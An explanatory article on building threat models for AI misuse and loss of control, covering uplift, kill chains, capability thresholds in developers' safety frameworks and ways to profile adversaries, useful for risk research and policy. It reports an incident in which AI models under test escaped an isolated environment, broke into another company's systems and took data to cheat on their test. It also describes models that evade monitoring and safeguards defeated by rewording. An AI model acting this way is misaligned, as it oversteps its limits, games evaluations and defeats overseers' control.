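# Setting threat models for AI misuse and loss of control when the adversary's capability is uncertain

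## What a threat model is and how it can be wrong

A threat model describes an adversary, its aim, the steps that lead to harm, and the barriers in its way. Threat modeling comes from cybersecurity and national security, where planners have to prepare for attacks that haven't happened yet. Companies that build frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) now use threat models to decide which dangers to test for, how capable an AI system must be before it needs stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards should prevent.

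A developer can measure what a model does in a test, but has to guess in part what a determined adversary would get out of it and what it might do on its own once it has access to real systems.

### The parts, and one example

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards institute, lists four things to write down for each danger: the malicious task, the actor who might attempt it, how that actor would use the model, and how harm would result. At the next stage, the developer judges how likely the harm is, taking into account barriers such as limits on access to physical materials and society's ability to defend itself.

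In this example, a small criminal group wants a ransom from a mid-sized company and has an AI agent, a model that can run programs and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. A Frontier Model Forum report on cyber risk recommends splitting such an attack into stages and stating the attacker's tools, skills and resources at each. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The percentages below are invented for illustration. Each is the chance that a step works if the earlier steps have worked.

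| Step | Barrier | Without AI | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a foothold in the network | Up-to-date software, wary staff | 50% | 50% |
| Spread to the important machines | Alarms, and the group's own lack of skill | 20% | 60% |
| Copy and lock the data | Access controls | 80% | 80% |
| Collect the ransom | Backups, police, banks | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | | 4% | 12% |

The last row comes from multiplying the steps. The agent triples the group's chance of success by helping only with the step the group was bad at. If the agent had instead raised the data-copying step from 80% to 95%, the total would have gone from 4% to just under 5%. This is why the Forum advises developers to look for bottlenecks, since a model can be very good at a task that was never holding the attacker back.

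*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the same idea with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is the skill, money, materials and access that the actor can bring. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI may add more. Advice on enriching uranium is worth little to someone without centrifuges or fissile material, but it may be worth a good deal to a state with a civilian nuclear programme. How dangerous a model is therefore depends on the actor and the harm.

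### Uplift and marginal risk

The rise from 4% to 12% is an example of uplift, which means that an AI system increases an adversary's chance of success or reduces the time, money or effort an attack takes. Even if an agent makes no single attack more likely to succeed, it may let the group attack ten companies in the time one used to take. An AI system can also give many beginners a small uplift each, and the Forum leaves open how to weigh that against a large uplift for one capable attacker.

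Testers can measure uplift by giving people a simulated version of the harmful task, some with the model and some without, and comparing how they do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this as the most direct of the common methods, since testers don't have to assume which step is the bottleneck. Developers' published thresholds for how much uplift is too much use words like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum's cyber report acknowledges that these words leave a good deal to each company's judgement.

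Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools and information allow. A model can give a criminal group a large uplift over having no AI but pose little marginal risk if the group could already download something equally good. Amazon's cyber threshold counts only uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applies the idea by dividing existing attacks on computer systems into seven steps and examining what AI adds to each.

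An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI. Many studies of weapons-related uplift compare the model with an internet search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing it with existing tools and commercial models, and finds that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. Two evaluators can therefore report very different marginal risks for the same model even if they agree on what it can do.

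Comparing each new model only with the models already on the market can hide a large increase in risk that builds up over many releases. If every release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against this kind of gradual increase, above all for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run. Once people have copied such a model, the company can't withdraw it as it could a model that it hosts itself.

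### Misuse and loss of control

The ransom attack is a case of misuse, which means harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI system. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. Here the AI system is the adversary, so the other parts of the threat model change too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three conditions for loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Propensity takes the place of the criminals' motive, but nobody can consult a record of the system's past offences to judge it.

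Sources disagree about how severe an outcome must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term remains "poorly defined". On the loosest reading, it would cover a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions, found no agreement that policymakers could use, and proposed a scale. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, divides the scale into three bands: deviation, which causes harm too limited to have national consequences; bounded loss of control, which is severe and hard to contain, but containable; and strict loss of control, which is permanent.

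An incident in July 2026 counts as loss of control under some definitions but not others. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment it believed to be isolated. The models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS calls this an early example of loss of control. It does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because nothing in the account suggests that control could not be regained. On the three-band scale, it looks like a deviation.

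The incident also doesn't fit clearly into either misuse or loss of control, because OpenAI's staff had set the models a hacking task, but the models chose a real victim. A person could also combine the two by deliberately instructing an AI system to escape oversight. A developer that writes separate threat models for malicious people and misbehaving systems may miss both cases.

### Who writes them

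Developers write most threat models for their own systems. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to each, and names the capabilities that would let an attacker carry out those scenarios. Independent evaluators and government bodies such as NIST and the UK AI Security Institute also publish guidance or run tests.

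A growing number of laws and commitments recommend that frontier developers assess severe risks but largely leave the method open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul. The code of practice under the EU law asks for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are. Nuclear engineers have had well-developed methods for assessing risk since the 1970s, but they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas nobody can do that for a general-purpose model working in an open-ended environment.

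The knowledge a good threat model needs is also scattered. Developers know their own models, but governments hold much of the knowledge about terrorist groups and past plots, and a good part of it is secret. NIST acknowledges that a company may be unable to simulate the time, infrastructure or niche expertise of a real attacker, and that some realistic simulations would be unethical. Often the company doesn't write down its assumptions about the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators should commit to these assumptions before they run a test, much as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

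### Calibrated and conservative estimates

Two analysts can give different numbers for the ransom example because one is making a calibrated estimate and the other a conservative one. A calibrated estimate aims to be right on average, so about one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. A conservative estimate is deliberately pessimistic for the sake of a decision, as when an engineer designs a bridge to hold twice the load she expects.

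NIST calls the deliberate part a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk the model actually presents, to allow for uncertainty in the tests. One reason to leave this buffer is that attackers may have more time, money or knowledge than the testers had.

Pessimistic estimates cause problems when they aren't labelled as pessimistic. Suppose a different expert estimates each step of the ransom attack, and each raises the figure a little to be safe, giving 70% for the foothold instead of 50%, then 80%, 95% and 70% for the remaining steps. None of these figures looks unreasonable, but multiplied together they give 37%, about three times the 12% in the table, and nobody chose that margin. A manager who takes the 37% for a best guess may then add a further margin.

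Tests can have the same hidden bias. When testers use a stand-in for a harmful task, NIST advises them to make it at least as easy as the real task. This helps them rule out a dangerous ability, because a model that fails the easy version will probably fail the hard one. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. NIST notes that inexpensive early benchmarks may suggest dangerous abilities that more rigorous and realistic testing does not confirm. Someone who treats the easy test as a forecast will overestimate the threat, and someone who later cites the absence of attacks as proof of bad forecasting may be judging a test result that was not a forecast.

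Jackson and colleagues note that it is hard to get well-calibrated figures from experts. Checking the calibration of figures for catastrophes is even harder, because the one-in-ten test requires many similar events, and threat modeling is meant to prevent them.

### Too low, too high, and where

Underestimating a threat leaves safeguards missing, while overestimating it blocks useful work and misdirects effort. The harm from overestimating is clear in cybersecurity, where defenders want the same skills as attackers. After the OpenAI intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days, according to CSIS. A rule barring everyone from capable cyber models would have denied Hugging Face that tool. The *International AI Safety Report* describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lead to useless or harmful policies,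 while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Deciding how to weigh these harms is separate from estimating the threat.

A threat model can be wrong about the AI system, the adversary or the barriers, and each kind of error needs a different remedy. Suppose the earlier figure of 12% for the whole attack is correct. Testers who gave the agent poor tools and saw it complete the spreading step only 30% of the time would estimate 6% instead. Better testing would fix that error, and NIST tells evaluators to account for any gap between their own effort and what an attacker could apply.

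Now suppose the testers measured the agent perfectly but made the wrong assumptions about the criminals. A better-funded group than they assumed buys stolen passwords, gets its foothold 90% of the time, and succeeds in about 22% of attacks. Finding this error takes knowledge of criminals, which further testing of the model would not provide. The Forum observes that companies' cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the highly skilled, well-resourced groups that may be able to do the most harm.

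A threat model can also misjudge the barriers. Companies' backups may not work, so more victims pay ransoms. An AI model's built-in safeguards are also barriers, and NIST describes them as often brittle. A model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if the adversary rewords it. OpenAI's isolated test environment was another barrier that people trusted too much.

Analysts also underestimate barriers. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found that access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work. That doesn't prove the effect was zero, and the result may not hold for later models. But anyone who forecast finished pathogens from the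 written protocols alone would have overlooked the barrier of doing the work by hand.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An analyst might put the chance that the agent spreads at 30% when it is really 60%, and assume that every victim pays when only half do. The resulting estimate for the ransom attack is 12%, which is correct. If the analyst then corrects the first figure after better testing but doesn't revisit the second, the estimate rises to 24%, twice the true risk.

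## From a harm scenario to a capability threshold

In the ransom example, the agent helped the criminals most at the step they were worst at. Developers use the same reasoning to decide, before any attack happens, which abilities in a model should worry them. They start from a disaster, work back through the steps an attacker would have to take, and set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes its thresholds as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model's biological skills could help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company should bring in stricter protection against misuse and theft.

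A developer derives a capability threshold from a harm scenario in seven steps. It chooses an outcome to prevent, names an adversary, lists the stages of the attack, and finds the stage that stops most adversaries today. It then describes the ability that would remove that obstacle, writes the description down as a threshold, and picks tests for it. Each step relies on the previous answer being right, so an early mistake ends up inside the threshold, where it is hard to spot.

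### Choosing the outcome

The derivation is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

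In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The harms it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. OpenAI therefore has two definitions of disaster, with dollar figures that differ more than a hundredfold. The choice of definition matters because causing a bigger disaster usually takes more capability. If a developer derives its capability thresholds only from attacks that kill thousands, a model may be able to help kill sixty people well before it reaches any threshold.

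OpenAI also filters dangers before it writes thresholds for them. Under the Preparedness Framework, a danger becomes a "tracked category" only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and the harm must be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with older tools. Finally, OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.

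That last criterion is practical, since a threshold that nobody can test for would never trigger anything, but it has nothing to do with how bad the danger is. The list of tracked categories therefore depends partly on what companies know how to measure, and a category can be missing from it even if the risk is large. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It leaves nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, among its "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. In the governance framework, OpenAI points to the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, such as getting fissile material, but adds that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

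### Naming the adversary and listing the steps

The choice of adversary determines which obstacles matter. A beginner may mainly need help with basic laboratory technique, which a trained virologist already knows. OpenAI names its adversaries clearly in biology, where its lower threshold concerns a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and its higher threshold concerns an expert.

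The Preparedness Framework's cybersecurity threshold describes what the model can do and the sort of target it can attack, but doesn't specify the attacker. The governance framework uses similar wording but adds that the help goes to "small organizations". A tool that removes a bottleneck for a five-person gang may do nothing for an intelligence agency with hundreds of hackers on staff, so testers can't tell whether a model removes a bottleneck unless they know which attacker the threshold is about.

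Once analysts have specified an adversary, they write out the attack as a kill chain, a military term for the sequence of steps an attack must pass through. It is called a chain because defenders hope to stop the attack by breaking any one link. In this example, a small group of hackers wants to black out a whole region for weeks. The percentages are again invented, and they multiply as in the ransom table. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to break in.

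| Step | What stands in the way | Group alone | Group with an exploit-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the power company's office network | Passwords, alert staff | 50% | 50% |
| Cross to the network that runs the equipment | Separation of the two networks | 20% | 20% |
| Build working exploits for the equipment | Rare expertise | 1% | 50% |
| Keep the power off for weeks | Operators who restore it by hand | 10% | 10% |
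| Whole attack | | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |

Writing the chain this way assumes that an attacker must take every step in it. An employee with a grudge could skip the first two. A group that burns down substations could skip the first three, and even a careful assessment of exploit-writing would not catch that. Writing the scenario down, as NIST asks, at least lets an outsider notice a missing route.

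Developers account for alternative routes by joining them with "or" in the threshold. OpenAI's higher biological threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a new threat, or one that can carry out the whole production process itself once someone connects it to the right equipment. The two routes have different obstacles, and a model might overcome one set long before the other.

### Finding the obstacle that matters

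In the blackout table, building the exploits is the hardest step. A model that does it well makes the attack 50 times more likely to succeed, so a developer would naturally set its threshold at the ability to write exploits for well-defended equipment.

Now suppose the group can buy working exploits from a broker, and the analysts don't know this. Without any AI, that step already had a 50% chance of success, and the whole attack had a 1 in 200 chance. A model that can write exploits adds nothing for this group, yet it crosses the threshold and triggers expensive safeguards. Another model is good at stopping operators from restoring the power, and it raises the chance of success at the last step from 10% to 80%. The attack now works one time in 25, eight times as often as before, but this model hasn't crossed any threshold. Both the false alarm and the miss happen because the analysts were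 wrong about the obstacle.

Developers can also miss an obstacle that stands behind another one. Suppose a simpler attack has two steps that each work 1% of the time, so the attack succeeds once in 10,000 tries. A model that makes the first step certain raises the chance to 1 in 100, and its developer may reasonably conclude that the second obstacle still protects everyone. If a later model, or a new commercial service unrelated to AI, then makes the second step certain too, the attack always works. The developer's tests of the first model were sound, but its threat model went out of date because it relied on an obstacle that others could remove.

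NIST wants developers to estimate a planned model's dangerous abilities before training it, based on those of similar existing models. This gives them time to prepare safeguards, but they must also decide which obstacle is important months before anyone can see what the new model is good at.

### Writing the threshold down

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for each tracked category, which are shortened here. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a way of causing severe harm that has no ready precedent, so OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still developing the model.

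| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
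| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

In both the biological and cyber thresholds, the High level covers known kinds of attack becoming available to more people or happening on a larger scale, and the Critical level covers attacks that nobody has seen before. The Frontier Model Forum's point about vague wording applies here too, because the help has to be "meaningful" and the targets "reasonably hardened".

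The date in the biological threshold addresses the problem of gradual increases described earlier. Because OpenAI compares every model with the tools of 2021, small improvements add up across releases instead of being judged separately. The disadvantage, which grows each year, is that the comparison ignores tools released since then. Once anyone can download a model that gives a novice the same help as a new model, the new model may exceed the threshold while adding almost no marginal risk.

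Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the biological and chemical danger in much the same way. Its CB-1 threshold covers weapons that aren't novel, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in version 3.3 of the policy "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, the model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

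Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the two wordings suggest different obstacles. Suppose a model lets a team that already has good virologists finish its work in two-thirds of the time. One could argue that the model had crossed the threshold under the old wording, but it probably hasn't under the new one, because the virologists are still doing the part that the model would have to take over. The new wording makes sense if the obstacle to novel weapons is that very few people in the world could design them. If such people can already be found and are limited by time, the old wording described the danger better. The choice depends on facts about weapons programmes that tests of the model can't establish.

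Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company derives them in a similar way, by studying the paths through which a model could cause severe harm and working out the minimum ability the model would need to play a part. But the wording it adopted in September 2025 differs in kind from OpenAI's because it includes part of the risk estimate in the threshold. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people try to cause harm and how well the world is defended.

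AI self-improvement raises a different problem because the clearest evidence may come too late. Either of two signs would indicate OpenAI's Critical level. The leading indicator is a research agent better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so the acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it.

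Anthropic has a threshold for sharply accelerated progress. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a November 2026 TechCrunch report, the company told prospective investors that no current model had crossed it but that a future one might soon. It also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately. Anthropic sometimes noticed late even though it has better data about its own speed of work than any outsider has about a terrorist group.

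### Choosing tests that stand in for the ability

Nobody can test the biological threshold directly by having novices make a dangerous pathogen. Developers instead use proxy tests, which are easier or safer tasks whose results should rise and fall with the ability they care about. For the blackout example, testers might ask a model to break into copies of industrial control software on an isolated network. For biology, they might ask it to work out why a harmless laboratory procedure has failed.

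A score on the laboratory questions means little unless several assumptions hold. The model has to be as helpful in a long, confused conversation with a beginner as it is on a well-written question. The beginner has to ask for help at the right moment and recognise a good answer. Troubleshooting also has to be what was stopping beginners. The gap described earlier between written protocols and finished laboratory work shows how much of a model's help on paper can fail to produce results in the laboratory.

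In its governance framework, OpenAI accepts, as NIST does, that these tests are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at proving one. Before each release it runs tests it calls "proxies", and it decides in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It then considers further evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model and more expensive tests by outsiders, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities, and it has treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't show that they were under it.

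The cut-off score is a weak point that gets little attention. No particular score on the troubleshooting questions, such as 80%, inherently corresponds to "meaningful" help, so someone has to choose the cut-off, perhaps by seeing how human experts do. Experts bring more to the laboratory than answers to questions, so a model that matches their score may still be much less useful than they are. It may also be more useful in one respect, because it is available to everyone at any hour.

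Google DeepMind's framework sets a lower "alert threshold" on its early-warning tests, intended to be reached before a model reaches the critical level and before the next round of testing. This margin protects against fast improvement between tests, but it doesn't help if the tests are a poor proxy for the capability of concern.

Some abilities undermine the tests meant to detect them. OpenAI describes the top of its provisional tiers for loss of control as a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its evading human control. A test that relies on monitoring might not distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one. OpenAI says that these tiers, except those for self-improvement, are exploratory and may change a lot.

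### What happens when a threshold is in the wrong place

A threshold that a company derives from one danger may also trigger protections against others. In OpenAI's framework, cybersecurity is the only tracked category in which a High rating directly requires strong safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, before large-scale internal use. The reasoning is that a model that can break into other people's computers might also be able to get past OpenAI's own controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique from April 2025, praised the new structure but raised moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the cyber one, because so much depended on it.

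The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 gives that worry some support, although thresholds weren't the only failure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) puts earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, at High in cybersecurity. A High rating was supposed to bring protections against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use. But OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its biggest training runs, and it acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

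The company therefore misjudged both what the model could do and when it could cause harm. Its threat model covered harm from models in use, inside or outside the company, but this model caused harm while staff were testing it. Better cyber tests alone might not have helped if the company had kept leaving test runs unmonitored.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. The written rule for Critical is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI set out stricter controls, paused the Astra work that didn't meet them, and let the rest continue. That may well satisfy the rule, but the rule left OpenAI to decide what a Critical standard was, and OpenAI did so when it already had the model.

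### Ability is not the same as risk

A capability threshold measures only what a model can do, even if it is set in the right place and tested perfectly. The amount of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they choose to use AI, and what stops them. Critics of capability thresholds therefore regard them as a proxy for risk, and sometimes a poor one.

The blackout example shows how poorly a model's ability alone indicates risk. With the exploit-writing model, each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success. If two groups each try once a year, the region should expect a successful attack about once a century. If one group tries every fifty years, the region should expect one about every 10,000 years. The risk differs a hundredfold, though the model and its test scores are the same. If the power company improves its manual controls, the risk falls without any change in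 the model. A threshold based on ability alone would require the same safeguards in all these cases.

Developers say they use capability thresholds because they can measure a model's abilities before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI can test a model this week, but it can't count the groups planning a blackout, and it might learn of a new one only from an attack. In a footnote to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that experience with released models is an important source of information about existing risks, but new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. People's intentions can also change faster than a company can react, particularly if it has already released a model that people can copy.

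This justifies using ability to trigger a closer look, but not treating it as a forecast. OpenAI separates the two by asking, once a model reaches High, how likely severe harm is in the setting where people will use the model, given its safeguards. If the threshold exaggerated the danger, this stage can correct the error, though with some delay and expense. Errors in the other direction are harder to catch, because a model that stays below every threshold may never get the closer look, even if it has the abilities some unlisted adversary needed. Capability thresholds are therefore weakest where the original list of scenarios was incomplete.

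DeepMind's phrase about expected harm addresses the objection more directly, but it makes the threshold harder to measure. No test of a model can show by itself that the model has added expected harm on a severe scale. Someone also has to make estimates about the adversaries and the barriers, and those estimates are the hardest part for outsiders to check.

Anthropic now relies somewhat less on thresholds and more on written arguments. According to AiNews, version 3 of its policy has it publish risk reports every three to six months covering abilities, threat scenarios and safeguards. AiNews also reports that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty in measuring capability thresholds, particularly in biology. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, addresses each threat model separately. Its part on misaligned models argues through a series of numbered claims, one of which is that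 the company's threat modeling is sufficient. Stating this as a claim gives an outside reviewer something specific to challenge, which a bare threshold doesn't, but it also makes it harder to say in advance what result would force the company to act.

### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, citing the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. As of the end of November, it does not appear to have published a new version, so the April 2025 definitions of High and Critical still stand. It has published parts of the new approach, but most of them concern when safeguards apply, with little about how much capability should trigger them.

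In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare, and OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from training to use by employees, and again before release. The company also now thinks it should train frontier models without live internet access. These changes address the mistaken assumption about place because they cover models that are unreleased or still in training.

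A more radical idea came on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposed that all frontier developers share a set of capability thresholds based on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the actual words of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

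(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

With perplexity as a shared standard, developers wouldn't have to agree on a harm scenario or reveal one. Two companies could also compare models, provided they used the same passages and counted words in the same way. But a perplexity threshold isn't based on any adversary or attack. Two models that predict text equally well would fall on the same side of it, even if one had months of extra training in hacking. OpenAI suggests that developers who want to go past the first threshold should have to show that they can still monitor their models, meaning that they can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and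 actions. That requirement makes sense if the concern is loss of control, but for the blackout, someone would still have to work out which step stops the attackers and whether the model would get them past it.

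## Describing the adversary

Developers often describe an adversary in only a few words, such as "a novice" or "a well-resourced group", and two testers who agree on the words may still recruit quite different people. In April 2026, Anthropic's policy gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of the "basic technical background" its lower biological threshold covers, so a recent biology graduate would count. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turned that phrase into rules for an Amazon study, which admitted people who were partway through a biology degree but excluded those who had completed one. If a model helps first-year students a lot and graduates very little, the two companies could reach opposite conclusions about it without either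 making a mistake.

For biological weapons, the Amazon rules also required participants to have taken at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics. A course in nutrition or ecology didn't count. For nuclear weapons, the rules set no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. These criteria are debatable, but anyone can check whether a given person meets them.

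"Well-resourced" is harder to define, and the definition can greatly affect a result. Suppose a model completes a difficult step in 2% of attempts. An adversary who can make five attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who can make a hundred has about an 87% chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the adversary can tell when one has worked. A tester who doesn't know the adversary's resources can't say which figure to report.

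A usable description has to specify the adversary's aim, knowledge, equipment, money, numbers and time precisely enough to set the conditions of a test.

### What developers publish

Zhang looked for descriptions of the adversary in the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by 21 April 2026, and copied every phrase about who might misuse a model for a cyberattack or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The most complete description, from the start-up Magic, is of a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft defines an expert as someone with PhD-level education but doesn't define "low-skilled". Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without giving amounts. Anthropic doesn't describe a cyber attacker, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't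 describe an attacker of either kind.

Some of these companies may keep fuller profiles in-house, but several also promise realistic tests. OpenAI wants its testers to approximate the high end of what attackers would get out of a model, and Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". Zhang objects that a test can be realistic only relative to a particular attacker. Eight hours of effort is realistic for a bored teenager but far too little for an intelligence agency.

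Zhang also found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, mostly haven't published descriptions of this kind. These developers arguably need such descriptions most, because they can't withdraw a model if they discover they planned for the wrong attacker.

### Six attributes

Zhang proposes that developers describe every adversary by the same six attributes, each divided into tiers. The proposal, a master's capstone submitted to Tsinghua University in June 2026, isn't an established standard, and Zhang doesn't report a trial by working evaluators. It is still a good checklist because a missing assumption shows up as an empty row.

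| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Writes prompts in an existing app; runs a model on its own machines; builds software and workflows around models; alters a model's parameters; makes new breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can carry it out and fix problems alone; has intuitive mastery |
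| Organisational capacity | One to four people doing everything; about 4–12 with an informal leader; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 under central command; 100 or more with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources that someone else controls; its own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
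| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. A brilliant virologist whose only experience with AI is asking a chatbot questions is at the bottom of the first row and near the top of the second. The table separates infrastructure, which the adversary already has, from money, which the adversary would still have to spend. A university laboratory counts as restricted infrastructure for a student who works there, even if she has only $500 in the bank.

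Zhang based the financial tiers on what real attackers have spent. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the middle tier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. These figures can help a tester choose a budget, but they describe attackers who worked before AI models could do any of the work.

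The time tiers have weaker support. For physical attacks, Zhang used a database of 1,360 US terrorism cases, of which only 272 had usable dates. Zhang gives the middle half of planning periods as 20 to about 95 days, but the quartiles in the same passage are 20 and 285 days. For cyberattacks, the figures measure how long intruders stayed in a network before someone noticed them, and the median was 14 days in 2025. As Zhang acknowledges, these figures leave out preparation before the break-in, whereas the terrorism figures cover only preparation. A tester who gave a hacking team 14 days based on that median would probably be giving it too little time.

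All six attributes describe what an adversary can do, so its motive has to be specified separately. Gupta and colleagues gave their participants a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a reason for the attack. Motive can change which obstacles matter. For example, one step in their biological scenario is protecting oneself from the agent, and an attacker who doesn't expect to survive can skip it.

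### RAND's five categories

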